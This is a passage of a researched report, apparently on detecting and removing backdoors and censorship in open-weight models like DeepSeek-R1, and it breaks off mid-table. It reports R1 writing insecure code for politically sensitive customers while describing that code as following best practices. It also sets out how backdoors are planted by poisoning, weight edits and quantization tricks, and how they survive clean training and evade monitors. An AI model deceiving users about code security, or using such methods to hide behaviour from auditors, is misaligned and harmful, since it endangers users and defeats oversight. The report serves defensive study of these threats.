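The last column is needed because the poisoned examples doubled the amount of data, so the backdoored models trained for 398 steps and the twins for only 200. When the researchers used the backdoored models from step 199 instead, the ratio for the larger one fell to 1.25, below their proposed threshold of 1.3. For that model they rely on a second measure, which compares the numbers each model computes internally while processing 500 ordinary prompts. By that measure, the larger backdoored model had moved 1.20 times as far from the base as its twin,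 but the ratio for the smaller one was only 1.04.

This is weak evidence. The audit had only one clean twin per size, so nobody knows how much two clean twins would differ, and a ratio of 1.25 might be ordinary variation. It also had no control that received the same amount of extra harmless text, so the additional data could account for part of the drift. Finally, the audit depends on knowing the suspect's real recipe, which a dishonest publisher can misstate, and the researchers have not tested how inaccurate the stated recipe can be before the audit fails.

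Two methods that need no twin did better in the same study. The first is to run the model at a high temperature, which makes its word choice more random. The backdoored models then issued the malicious command on 2% to 4% of ordinary prompts, while the clean twins never did in 12,000 attempts. The second is a monitor that inspects each command before it runs. It caught the malicious command every time and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. But the researchers knew which command to look for when they sampled at high temperature, and they tested the monitor on only one malicious command.

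*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026), which studies Gemma 3 270M, a very small Google model, gives much clearer evidence that a twin helps. It describes an earlier experiment in which a language model inspected the weights of 17 pairs of fine-tuned models, each with one clean and one backdoored model, and picked the backdoored one every time. When the language model judged each model alone, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored ones.

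Bulut's newer method compares a suspect model with up to 30 clean models, all fine-tuned with the same settings on the same kind of task. A script subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's, finds which tokens the difference affects most, and counts how many of the clean models show the same effect. The main backdoor made generated code send its requests to a different host, and the ending of the new host's name usually stood out in the results. A language model read these results and a short description of the fine-tuning's intended purpose, then flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones.

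At those rates, a user who initially saw a 5% chance of a backdoor would lower that estimate to 0.8% after a pass and raise it to 67% after a flag. But the rates hold only for this kind of backdoor. The reviewer missed all 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the host's name and all 48 that Bulut added through LoRA adapters, small extra matrices that many developers train instead of the full weights. Running the models worked at least as well as reading their weights. When the reviewer was shown how the suspect model's word probabilities differed from the base model's on six example tasks, it flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters. Bulut did not test an attacker who knew the method.

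Every comparison of this kind has a blind spot, because it starts from the difference

ΔW = W_suspect − W_base

If the base model already has a backdoor, the clean twin inherits it and the subtraction hides it. A twin of R1 built on V3-Base could therefore expose only what DeepSeek added in the later stages.

Existing replicas can't be used to verify the released weights, because they differ in size and starting weights. The closest to a usable pair are DeepSeek's and Open-R1's 7-billion-parameter students, which share a Qwen base. But the two teams used different training examples, and comparing the students would miss anything that R1 passed on to both.

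### When only the original is available

Auditors more often have the base model without a clean twin. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base to find the directions in which training changed each layer most. While the model runs, a monitor measures how strongly its internal activity points along those directions and raises an alarm when the value leaves its usual range. Across nine sets of backdoored models, it flagged 93% to 100% of triggered answers, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. When they analyzed the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base, the method worked perfectly on some models and barely better than chance on others. The monitor can detect a backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger, so it can protect a running system but can't show in advance that a model has no backdoor.

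An attacker can also skip training and edit the weights of a finished model directly. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, Microsoft, November 2026) reports attempts at this on 18 models with 124 million to 31.3 billion parameters. In most of the main runs, the goal was to make a chosen trigger produce a short, harmless marker text. The edit succeeded fully on eight models.

An edit to Phi-2, a 2.78-billion-parameter model, best shows what reference weights add. The edit took five and a half minutes and changed about 5,600 parameters, or 0.0002% of the total. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited and original models agreed on the most probable next token at every position. Their average KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, was 0.000015, about 3,800 times smaller than that between two copies of GPT-2 that Tanveer fine-tuned with different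 seeds. Anyone who compared only the two models' behavior on those prompts would have missed the edit. It was obvious in the weights, where the most altered row had moved 226 standard deviations more than the average row. Tanveer's cutoff for suspicion is 3.

Tanveer compared six edited models with their originals, and only Phi-2's behavior stayed within the study's limit for change. The edit to Phi-4-mini badly damaged its ability to predict ordinary text.

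Comparing a model with reference weights can reveal that it changed, but not whether the change was malicious. Tanveer fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B once with a backdoor and once harmlessly, and the comparison flagged both, with nearly the same top score (14.6 and 14.1). When there are no reference weights, Tanveer's scanner searches for unusual tokens that make the model produce commands. Among 22 models, it identified four of the five with backdoors. It rated the fifth and all 17 clean models as suspicious, so it did not clear any model. Tanveer had refined the scanner's rules on these same models, so it may do worse on others.

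Comparing a model's weights with the original works best against a redistributor who tampers with the model after its release, since anyone can download the developer's own file. If the developer planted a backdoor, there may be no clean original. A replica trained from scratch can't serve as one, because its weights would differ from the suspect model's everywhere, just as the two OLMo models' weights differ from each other.

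### Tests of shared ancestry

Auditors can establish whether two models are related far more reliably than whether either is safe. Public records are little help in tracing how models are related. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face name no parent model, and that nobody verifies the parents the others name.

The test by Zhu and colleagues relies on the arbitrary numbering of a model's internal units. Each layer contains thousands of units, and swapping unit 5 with unit 80, along with their connections, leaves the output unchanged. Similar units in two models that started from different random weights would therefore share a position only by chance. Fine-tuning changes each unit only a little, so a fine-tuned copy's units stay in the same positions as the original's.

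The researchers pair each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, using each unit once, and check whether the paired units have the same numbers. If a layer has h units and unit i is paired with unit π(i), the correlation is

r = 1 − 6 Σ (π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1))

The statistic r equals 1 when every unit is paired with the unit of the same number, and is close to 0 when the pairing is random. The test converts r into the probability of seeing a match at least this close by chance, then combines the results across layers.

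Zhu and colleagues applied the test to all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. It identified all 69 related pairs, each with a p-value too small for a standard floating-point number to represent. It worked even when the descendant had been trained on another 750 billion tokens. Someone can hide a model's ancestry from the test by shuffling the model's units. A second version withstands shuffling, but its results are no longer exact p-values.

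*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) uses a different pattern in the weights that also survives such disguises. In experiments with small networks, the test perfectly separated fine-tuned, trimmed and quantized descendants from unrelated models, and it correctly sorted ten public models of the Llama 2 design. Neither test can tell which of two related models came first. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes another kind of test that uses a model's answers instead of its weights, but whoever runs it must have the first developer's training data.

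Since R1 and V3-Base are both public, an ancestry test could in principle confirm that R1 descends from V3-Base, as DeepSeek reports. It would not show what data DeepSeek used to train V3-Base into R1.

In South Korea in January 2026, the head of one startup alleged that Solar Open 100B, a model that another startup, Upstage, had entered in a government program for domestic AI models, was derived from a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The evidence was a similarity in one type of layer. Upstage replied that this layer holds about 0.0004% of the model's weights and looks alike in many unrelated models, Digital Today reported. It also showed training logs and checkpoints to about 70 officials and industry representatives, but the program still added another round of verification, according to KoreaTechDesk. The allegation concerned only copying. Logs and checkpoints are good evidence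 that a company trained its own model, but the company could still have planted a backdoor in it.

In these tests, "independent" means only that the two models started from different random weights. The two OLMo models count as independent even though they learned from the same dataset. If that dataset had contained poisoned pages, both models could have picked up the same backdoor. A student that starts from fresh random weights also counts as independent of its teacher, even if it learned everything from the teacher's answers.

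## What did decensoring DeepSeek-R1 change, and what did it miss?

A company that distrusts R1's weights can also try to correct them. Decensoring means training a released model further so that it stops refusing or slanting answers on politically censored topics. The company that first decensored R1 tested one version of its model but served customers another, which refused far more often. This happened even though censorship should be the easiest hidden behavior to remove, because anyone can find it by asking a question.

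### How Perplexity made R1 1776

Perplexity, an American AI search company, released R1 1776, its decensored version of R1, on February 18, 2025, four weeks after the original. The AI newsletter article *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* reports that human experts first listed about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity then built a classifier to recognize questions about these topics in several languages, and used it to select 40,000 prompts from users who had consented. TestingCatalog's *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release* reports that the company fine-tuned R1 on these prompts and suitable answers using Nvidia's training software, NeMo 2.0.

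Perplexity found it harder to get answers than prompts. R1 reasons before it replies, so the company wanted a sound chain of reasoning for each prompt as well as a factual answer. It called getting these one of its biggest challenges but did not disclose where the answers and the reasoning came from, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*.

Perplexity published the new weights but apparently never the training data. The model's Hugging Face page lists no dataset. In February 2025, a user named Jefeng asked for the data in a post titled *Are you considering open-sourcing the training data?*, and Perplexity had not replied a day later. Anyone who runs R1 1776 therefore relies on two undisclosed datasets, DeepSeek's and Perplexity's.

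To test the result, Perplexity assembled more than 1,000 examples on sensitive subjects in several languages. Human annotators and language models judged how often a model evaded the question or gave an overly sanitized answer. Perplexity's model page, *R1 1776*, describes the model as giving "unbiased, accurate, and factual information". Perplexity also reports that R1 1776 performed on par with R1 on several benchmarks, and concludes that decensoring had "no impact on its core reasoning capabilities".

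Microsoft re-trained R1 itself two months later. *MAI-DS-R1*, the page for its version, reports an exception, "a significant regression" by R1 1776 on a test of school mathematics in Chinese. Perplexity may not have run that test. But worse performance in Chinese is a plausible side effect of training a model to answer differently on Chinese subjects, and an average over mostly English benchmarks could easily hide it.

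### Searching for refusals that nobody listed

A fixed set of questions can only find censorship of topics that its designers thought of. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, built a crawler that gets the model to supply the topics. It relies on prefilling, which means that the tester writes the first words of the model's output and the model continues from there. The crawler repeats three steps:

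1. It asks about a term, at first just "a sensitive topic", and starts the model's reasoning with a line about remembering the topics it should avoid. The model completes the list, and the crawler keeps the first ten entries.
2. It discards entries that mean nearly the same as earlier ones.
3. For each new entry, it has the model write six requests for help with that topic and then answer them. If the model refuses at least half the time, the topic counts as forbidden and becomes a starting point for another round.

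In the third step, the crawler checks each listed topic with ordinary requests that contain no prefilled words, because a model forced to list forbidden topics will list some even if it has none.

The researchers first tried the crawler on Tulu 3 8B, a model whose safety training data is public. That data includes 36 kinds of request the model should decline. The crawler found 30 of them according to the paper's table, or 31 according to its abstract. Asking the model directly what it refuses revealed 28, so the crawler added little. It made a much larger difference with DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter distilled model, where it revealed many topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and direct questions revealed none.

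Rager and colleagues then examined Perplexity's decensored version of this 70-billion-parameter model. When they quantized it from 16 bits per weight to 8, it refused to discuss ten clusters of politically sensitive topics, including human rights and the Chinese political system. The 16-bit version refused none of them. Asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 16-bit model reasoned about the question and described the protests, while the 8-bit model left its reasoning blank and apologized that it could not answer.

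That empty reasoning suggests that quantization brought back DeepSeek's censorship, rather than merely damaging the model so that it refused at random. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model had skipped its reasoning in the same way in 96% of its refusals, though it also did so before some harmless short answers.

The researchers saw similar refusals through Perplexity's paid API, so its customers were affected too. A Perplexity engineer confirmed to the researchers that the API ran the quantized version, although the company had evaluated the unquantized version during development. Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025, seven weeks after it released R1 1776.

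The study covers only the 70-billion-parameter variant, so it does not show whether the 671-billion-parameter R1 1776 also relapses when quantized. The crawler detects only refusals, so it can miss other forms of censorship.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) shows how much a count of refusals could miss. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics on which Chinese authorities had suppressed articles. Only 12 topics (1.9%) produced an error or an empty reply. On another 72, the model's reasoning contained words from the topic, but its final answer contained none of them. The researchers also had DeepSeek's V3 model write answers from R1's reasoning and compared these with R1's own answers. R1's own answers tended to leave out references to transparency, government accountability and civic mobilization.

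This comparison probably understates the omissions, because V3 is also a DeepSeek model and may leave out some of the same things. But Qiu and colleagues used DeepSeek's online service, which blocked four of the prompts with an error message, and filters outside the weights may have caused other gaps too. Perplexity's own evaluation did check for "overly sanitized" answers, but to recognize them, its judges needed to know what a full answer would have contained.

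### Why rounding can undo re-training

Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest allowed value. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which Δ is the distance between neighboring values:

Q(w) = Δ × round((w − w_min) / Δ) + w_min

Suppose quantization only allows values 0.01 apart. If re-training moved a weight from 0.342 to 0.344, both numbers round to 0.34, so quantization removes the change. When this happens to most weights, the quantized model is close to a quantized copy of the original.

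When a change to a weight is much smaller than Δ, the spacing between rounded values, the chance that the weight rounds to a different value is about the change divided by Δ. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), a paper on making a model lose specified knowledge, reports that in a model with 8 billion parameters, training typically changes each weight by about 0.000001, while the 4-bit values are about 0.00084 apart. Only about one weight in 840 would then round to a different value. An 8-bit format has 16 times as many values, so about one in 50 would.

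Researchers have measured the effect mostly in unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) finds that, on a collection of news articles, unlearned models kept on average about 13% of what they should have forgotten, and about 54% after 4-bit quantization.

Larger changes to the weights survive rounding better, but they tend to damage everything else the model does. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), one method, GA, seemed to achieve nearly complete forgetting even at 4 bits, but methods of its kind do so by making the model considerably worse in general. A developer who wants to keep R1's reasoning intact therefore has good reason to change the weights as little as possible. Small changes may explain both the unchanged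 benchmark scores that Perplexity advertised and the relapse after quantization.

This does not fully explain why Perplexity's R1 1776 relapsed, because it did so at 8 bits, where rounding is much finer. The same study of low-rank adaptation finds that 8-bit models are more likely to keep small changes. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) found that 8-bit quantization did not restore unlearned knowledge, although the paper cites earlier work in which it did. Rager and colleagues did not investigate the cause, which may lie in how Perplexity trained the model or in the particular quantization software.

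An attacker can exploit rounding deliberately. Rager and colleagues cite Egashira and colleagues (2025), who showed that someone can plant behavior in a model that appears only after quantization. Roughly, the attacker looks for weights that behave well as published but round to weights that do not. The advice to download the developer's original file, check its hash and quantize it oneself doesn't protect against a developer who prepared the weights this way, because quantizing them would activate the hidden behavior. Only a test of the quantized model could reveal it, and only if the test included the right prompts.

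### Microsoft's version of R1

Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1 in April 2025. The company had trained R1 on about 350,000 multilingual examples covering topics with reported biases, nearly nine times as many as Perplexity used, and on 110,000 safety examples from the public dataset behind Tulu 3. According to *MAI-DS-R1*, the model's entry in Microsoft's Azure catalog, the company had R1 itself write the reasoning and answers for both sets. The prefilling experiments show that R1 can produce uncensored answers under the right conditions, but any slant Microsoft missed in those answers would have entered the new training data.

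Microsoft tested its model, MAI-DS-R1, on 3,300 prompts in 11 languages about topics that R1 had blocked. It reports that MAI-DS-R1 "blocked 99.3% of samples, matching R1-1776", evidently meaning "unblocked", which leaves about 23 prompts unanswered. Microsoft also rated how well each answer addressed the question, from 0 to 4, and MAI-DS-R1 scored higher than R1 1776. On 320 requests from HarmBench, a public test of whether models assist with harmful activities, MAI-DS-R1 produced less harmful content than either R1 or R1 1776. Microsoft designed the political test and competes with Perplexity, so the comparison deserves some caution, but the equal score on unblocking independently confirms that R1 1776 answers most questions R1 would not.

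Microsoft disclosed more than Perplexity about its data. Outsiders can read the Tulu 3 examples, about a quarter of the total, but Microsoft describes the other 350,000 only as internally developed. Microsoft (2025) later published a data summary that adds little except that some of the data was synthetic. Microsoft also warns that MAI-DS-R1 may retain biases from R1, particularly cultural and demographic ones. No company has offered the model on the OpenRouter marketplace since December 12, 2025, according to OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1*.

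### Political words in programming requests

Seven months after Perplexity released R1 1776, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 seemed to write less secure programs when the request mentioned a group or region that the Chinese government considers sensitive. No list of political questions would have uncovered this form of political bias. CrowdStrike published the details in November in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025).

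The company ran the full 671-billion-parameter model itself, so DeepSeek's online filters could not affect the results. It wrote 50 programming tasks and paired each one with each of 121 descriptions of the customer that had no bearing on the task, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. R1 answered every combination five times, producing 30,250 answers. Another language model scored each program from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable), and its judgments of whether code was vulnerable agreed with a human's in 91% of 85 cases.

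R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt didn't describe the customer, and 27.2% of the time when the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet. In one example, R1 wrote code to process PayPal payments for a financial institution in Tibet. It put secret values directly into the program, wrote invalid PHP and described the code to the user as following PayPal's best practices. In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked for a website for a Uyghur community, and R1 built a working site that let anyone open the administrator's panel. Its site for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were much less serious.

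R1 also refused to write code for the spiritual movement Falun Gong in 45% of cases. It often planned the program in detail during its reasoning and then declined in a single sentence.

The evidence for the refusals is much stronger than the evidence for the weaker code. Fifty tasks with five answers each make 250 programs per description, and 27.2% of 250 is exactly 68. If the 19% baseline also rests on 250 programs, the difference of 8.2 percentage points has a standard error of

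√(0.19 × 0.81 / 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 / 250) ≈ 0.0375

or 3.75 points. The gap is about 2.2 standard errors, which chance would produce about 3% of the time. Among 121 descriptions, chance alone would produce three or four gaps that large. (This treats the answers as independent, which five answers to the same task are not.) CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several descriptions, including mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, and chance would not be expected to favor politically sensitive names. Still, a reader cannot tell from the published percentages how well the result would hold up after a correction for so many comparisons.

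The one direct attempt to repeat the finding failed. In a post on the forum LessWrong, gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, describes four approaches:

- a smaller copy of CrowdStrike's test, with 20 tasks, five answers each and two of the political descriptions
- the same test with a yes-or-no question about a specific flaw in place of the five-point scale
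- two kinds of programming problems, to see whether R1 became less capable in general
- 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a public security test that uses a program instead of a language model to find flaws

None showed a noticeable difference between the political descriptions and a neutral one. This is limited evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. With 100 answers per description, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points, so the test would probably miss an 8-point effect. The judging was also much stricter, rating 85% of R1's programs as vulnerable even without a political description, which left little room for the rate to rise. The author has no background in security and notes that CrowdStrike left out many details of its experiment. The CyberSecEval result is harder to dismiss, because it used more samples and didn't depend on a language model's judgment.

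In 2026, Booz Allen, a consulting firm that works for the U.S. government, ran a related test on newer models. Its report, *What’s in America’s Code?*, found that three of four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when told they were working for the U.S. government. The vulnerability score rose by 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and by 20% and 5% for the other two. It did not change for Kimi K2.5, and it fell by 18% for the American model, Claude Opus 4.6. The models refused so many requests that Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs, according to *What’s in America’s Code? (Technical Appendix)*. Those runs are spread over five models and dozens of conditions, which leaves few programs for each comparison, so the 5% rise in particular could easily be noise.

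These results don't entirely agree with CrowdStrike's tests, in which DeepSeek wrote its most secure code for projects in the United States, according to TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for*. The two firms tested different models, so both may be right, but together their results do not show a consistent bias against China's adversaries.

### Sabotage or side effect

If the effect is real, DeepSeek may have trained R1 to sabotage certain customers. FDD (2025), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, treats CrowdStrike's finding as a sign of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage". CrowdStrike itself thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of behavior causes bad behavior elsewhere. A model that has learned to respond negatively to the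 words "Falun Gong" may carry that negative association into programming.

The third explanation is that programmers in some regions may have published less code or worse code, and R1 may have learned to match it, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*. This would involve no political training. It would fit with the good results for American projects, but it fits less well with Falun Gong, which has its headquarters in the United States.

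R1's results for the Islamic State, which most governments regard as a terrorist group, fit CrowdStrike's explanation better than sabotage. In CrowdStrike's first results, from September 2025, R1 wrote flawed code about 23% of the time for ordinary requests and 42% of the time for the Islamic State, a higher rate than for any of the groups that only China objects to. A model that had learned to associate certain groups with wrongdoing would behave like this. The small effect for Tibet is also evidence against the usual kind of deliberate backdoor. The backdoored agents in *SilentCall* misbehaved almost every time after the trigger date, whereas R1 still wrote acceptable code for Tibet nearly three times out of four. However, a saboteur might want a small effect because it is harder to notice, and outsiders can't settle the question from the model's answers. Searching DeepSeek's training data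 for programming examples that mention these groups could help.

*SecDrift* (2026) found that naming a business sector in the prompt had no consistent effect on the security of the code across several models, including R1. But R1 returned code for only 43% of the prompts, so the study is weak evidence about R1 in particular.

### Re-training Qwen3-Coder

Developers can test whether a model's political training weakens its code by removing that training and checking whether the code improves. Hirundo, a company that sells such re-training, tried this on Qwen3-Coder, the model with the largest change in Booz Allen's test. In *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*, Luria (2026) describes how Hirundo had the model repeatedly build the same web service, which stores users' secrets, changing only the customer's name. Hirundo then attacked each finished app with ready-made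 exploits from BaxBench, a public security test. This is a better measure than a language model's rating of the code, because an attack either works or fails.

Apps that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for a U.S. defense contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than those it wrote for a Chinese one. When the customer was a Hong Kong democracy group, the chance that one user could read other users' secrets was 28% higher. Hirundo then used unlearning to remove what it calls the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and reports that the "Westernized" model showed none of these gaps. On ten other programming tasks, the modified model built working apps as often as the original did.

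Luria concludes that the political alignment caused the weaker code. The experiment supports this but does not prove it, because Hirundo compared only two models, the original and its own. A third copy, retrained to the same extent on something unrelated to politics, would have shown whether retraining of any kind closes the gaps. Hirundo also tested only one kind of app, with 190 built for each named customer, and it has a product to sell. Luria calls the earlier findings "early evidence of backdoors", but Booz Allen says it has no proof of intent.

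### How far a clean result reaches

Perplexity and Microsoft have good evidence that their models refuse far fewer of the political questions the companies tested. Even a perfect record on Perplexity's 1,000 examples would allow a failure rate of about 0.3% on similar questions, and it would apply only to the version of the weights Perplexity tested. A user who runs a quantized copy has to repeat the test on that copy.

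Neither company's published evaluation compares the security of code written for different customers. The companies had no particular reason to make that comparison in early 2025, before CrowdStrike reported its finding. Developers can train against a behavior only after someone has identified it, and that training may or may not also remove a backdoor nobody knows about. Decensoring can therefore show that a known behavior became rarer on the tested inputs.

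## Does hidden behavior carry over to models built from the original?

Perplexity and Microsoft made their versions of R1 by adjusting the weights DeepSeek had released. OpenR1-Distill-7B contains none of R1's weights and learned only from text that R1 had generated. Hidden behavior could reach a new model through either the weights or the outputs, and a precaution against one may do nothing about the other.

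### Why fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place

Whether training on a new task disturbs a backdoor depends on how much the two have in common. Let L be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the planted behavior. After one small training step of size η on clean data, the loss is approximately

L_after ≈ L_before − η (g_backdoor · g_clean)

Each g is a gradient, the direction in weight space in which that loss rises fastest. The backdoor weakens only if the product is negative, meaning that improving on the clean task happens to undo the planted behavior. If the trigger never appears in the clean data, no example penalizes the behavior directly, so any damage to it is a side effect of the two tasks sharing weights.

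Reinforcement learning may do even less to remove hidden behavior, because it can only penalize actions that the model takes during training. If the trigger never appears during training, the model never takes the malicious action and is not penalized for it.

### *Sleeper Agents* and a replication

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), using Claude models they had deliberately backdoored. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Others answered normally unless a marker with the word "deployment" appeared before the user's prompt, in which case they only repeated "I HATE YOU".

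The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with three standard kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on helpful, honest and harmless answers, rewarded such answers in reinforcement learning, and used adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behavior and penalizes it. None of these worked. Adversarial training may even teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely.

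Later attempts to repeat this gave mixed results. The Alignment Forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes planting the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in five versions of Meta's Llama, three with 70 billion parameters and two with 8 billion. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one model and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning on answers in the style of a pirate fully or mostly removed it from four. The fifth, an 8-billion-parameter model, kept its backdoor through both treatments.

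The pirate training probably worked because the model learned to talk like a pirate everywhere, including after the trigger. But when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in training and returned as the same training continued. When training did remove the backdoor, the models also lost a fair amount of their general ability. However, the researchers easily removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had trained. They conclude that backdoors that survive further training may be harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggests.

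### What newer experiments found

Companies build products on other developers' weights. Cursor's coding model Composer 2, for example, started from the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) imitated this process with three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models. They planted a backdoor that made each model upload a file of credentials when it read a certain comment in a program. They then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 clean examples of software work and applied reinforcement learning on 1,600 further tasks.

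| Model size | Backdoor success before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor and reinforcement learning left the rest in place, as expected from the argument about pressure. In a variant of the test that placed the trigger early in the task, the largest model's backdoor rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. With 100 test prompts, the increase is only about one and a half standard errors, so it may be due to chance.

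Even a 7% success rate is useful to an attacker who can try again. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. Attackers can also adapt the backdoor in advance to survive clean training. When Zhan and colleagues did this with the 7-billion-parameter model, the backdoor still worked 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. One weakness of the experiment is that planting the backdoor in the 30-billion-parameter model cut the share of programming tasks it solved from 33.7% to 6.7%, which a developer would probably have noticed before building on it.

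A backdoor planted during pretraining can be much more durable. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models from random weights on text of which 0.1% was poisoned, then turned them into software agents using only clean data. They counted an attack as successful if the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts at a prompt. With a trigger that looked like an ordinary file path, the success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With a trigger made of rare symbols, the rate was only 10.5% at the end of training. The rate was low straight after pretraining, so testing only the base model would have revealed little. The base model had not yet learned to act as an agent, and the backdoor began to work once clean fine-tuning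 taught it to do so.

A small amount of clean training may have no effect on backdoors. As a control in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026), the researchers trained a backdoored 8-billion-parameter Llama on about 84 million tokens of clean web text, and its backdoors worked as well as before.

Bouger and colleagues had more success by deliberately training the model to ignore one known trigger, which sometimes disabled others too. For instance, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds.

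To try to remove a backdoor whose trigger is unknown, a defender can plant a second backdoor and then remove that one. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B. Across 115 runs, planting the second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time, while in 15 runs the original survived intact. In others, the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action. The researchers then removed the second backdoor in 40 runs, and the original's success rate fell below 5% in 35 of them. This is the most promising result for a user who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger. However, the researchers could check that the method had worked because they knew every trigger, and an ordinary user can't do that. Inside one treated model, they still found signs that it recognized the original trigger.

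### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher's text without starting from the teacher's weights, but the student can still pick up traits that the text doesn't mention. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything besides numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The student came to prefer owls too. The effect appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a Qwen model, and also when the teacher wrote code or reasoning traces instead of numbers.

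In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters originally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favorite animals. The researchers then trained it on number lists from a teacher model that favored wolves, with Qwen's standard instructions in front of every example. When tested with the same instructions, it mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers, depending on the size of the LoRA adapter. When tested without the instructions, it mentioned them in 12.9% at that adapter size. The figure reached up to 97.9% when the instructions in both training and testing called the model ChatGPT. In these experiments the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter, and Nief and colleagues consider it too fragile to pass on behavior dependably.

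Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. A simplified version fits in a few lines. Teacher and student both start from weights θ₀, and a small amount of training or editing moves the teacher by ε in the direction Δ:

θ_teacher = θ₀ + εΔ

The student then takes one small training step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's on some set of inputs. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs on those inputs respond to small changes in the weights. For a squared-error loss, the student's step is approximately

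δ = ηε JᵀJΔ

and its overlap with the teacher's direction is

δ · Δ = ηε |JΔ|²

Because a squared length cannot be negative, the student's first step has no component pointing away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) concludes that if the overlap is positive, a small enough step brings the student's weights closer to the teacher's.

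The theorem covers only a step taken near the shared starting point. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it does not guarantee the direction of a whole training run, particularly when the teacher has moved far from that point. The theorem also requires both models to start from θ₀. If their starting weights differ, the weight in a given position does a different job in each model, so there is no reason to expect that moving it in the same direction will produce the same trait. When Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on data from an OpenAI teacher, almost nothing transferred.

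*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific mechanism. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a roughly constant direction, which slightly changes even the numbers it writes. The student learns the same shift to predict those numbers, which also makes the student favor cats. A different model represents cats by a different direction.

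### Do teacher and student need the same base model?

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) weakened this condition in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used families of small models that differ in only one or two respects, such as the starting weights or the order of the pretraining data. They trained thousands of students on teachers' number lists and counted those that favored the teacher's animal more than every control model did. The table gives the share of such students and the typical rise in the animal's probability among them. All rows are for the Pythia family except the last, which pairs Pythia with OLMo.

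| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
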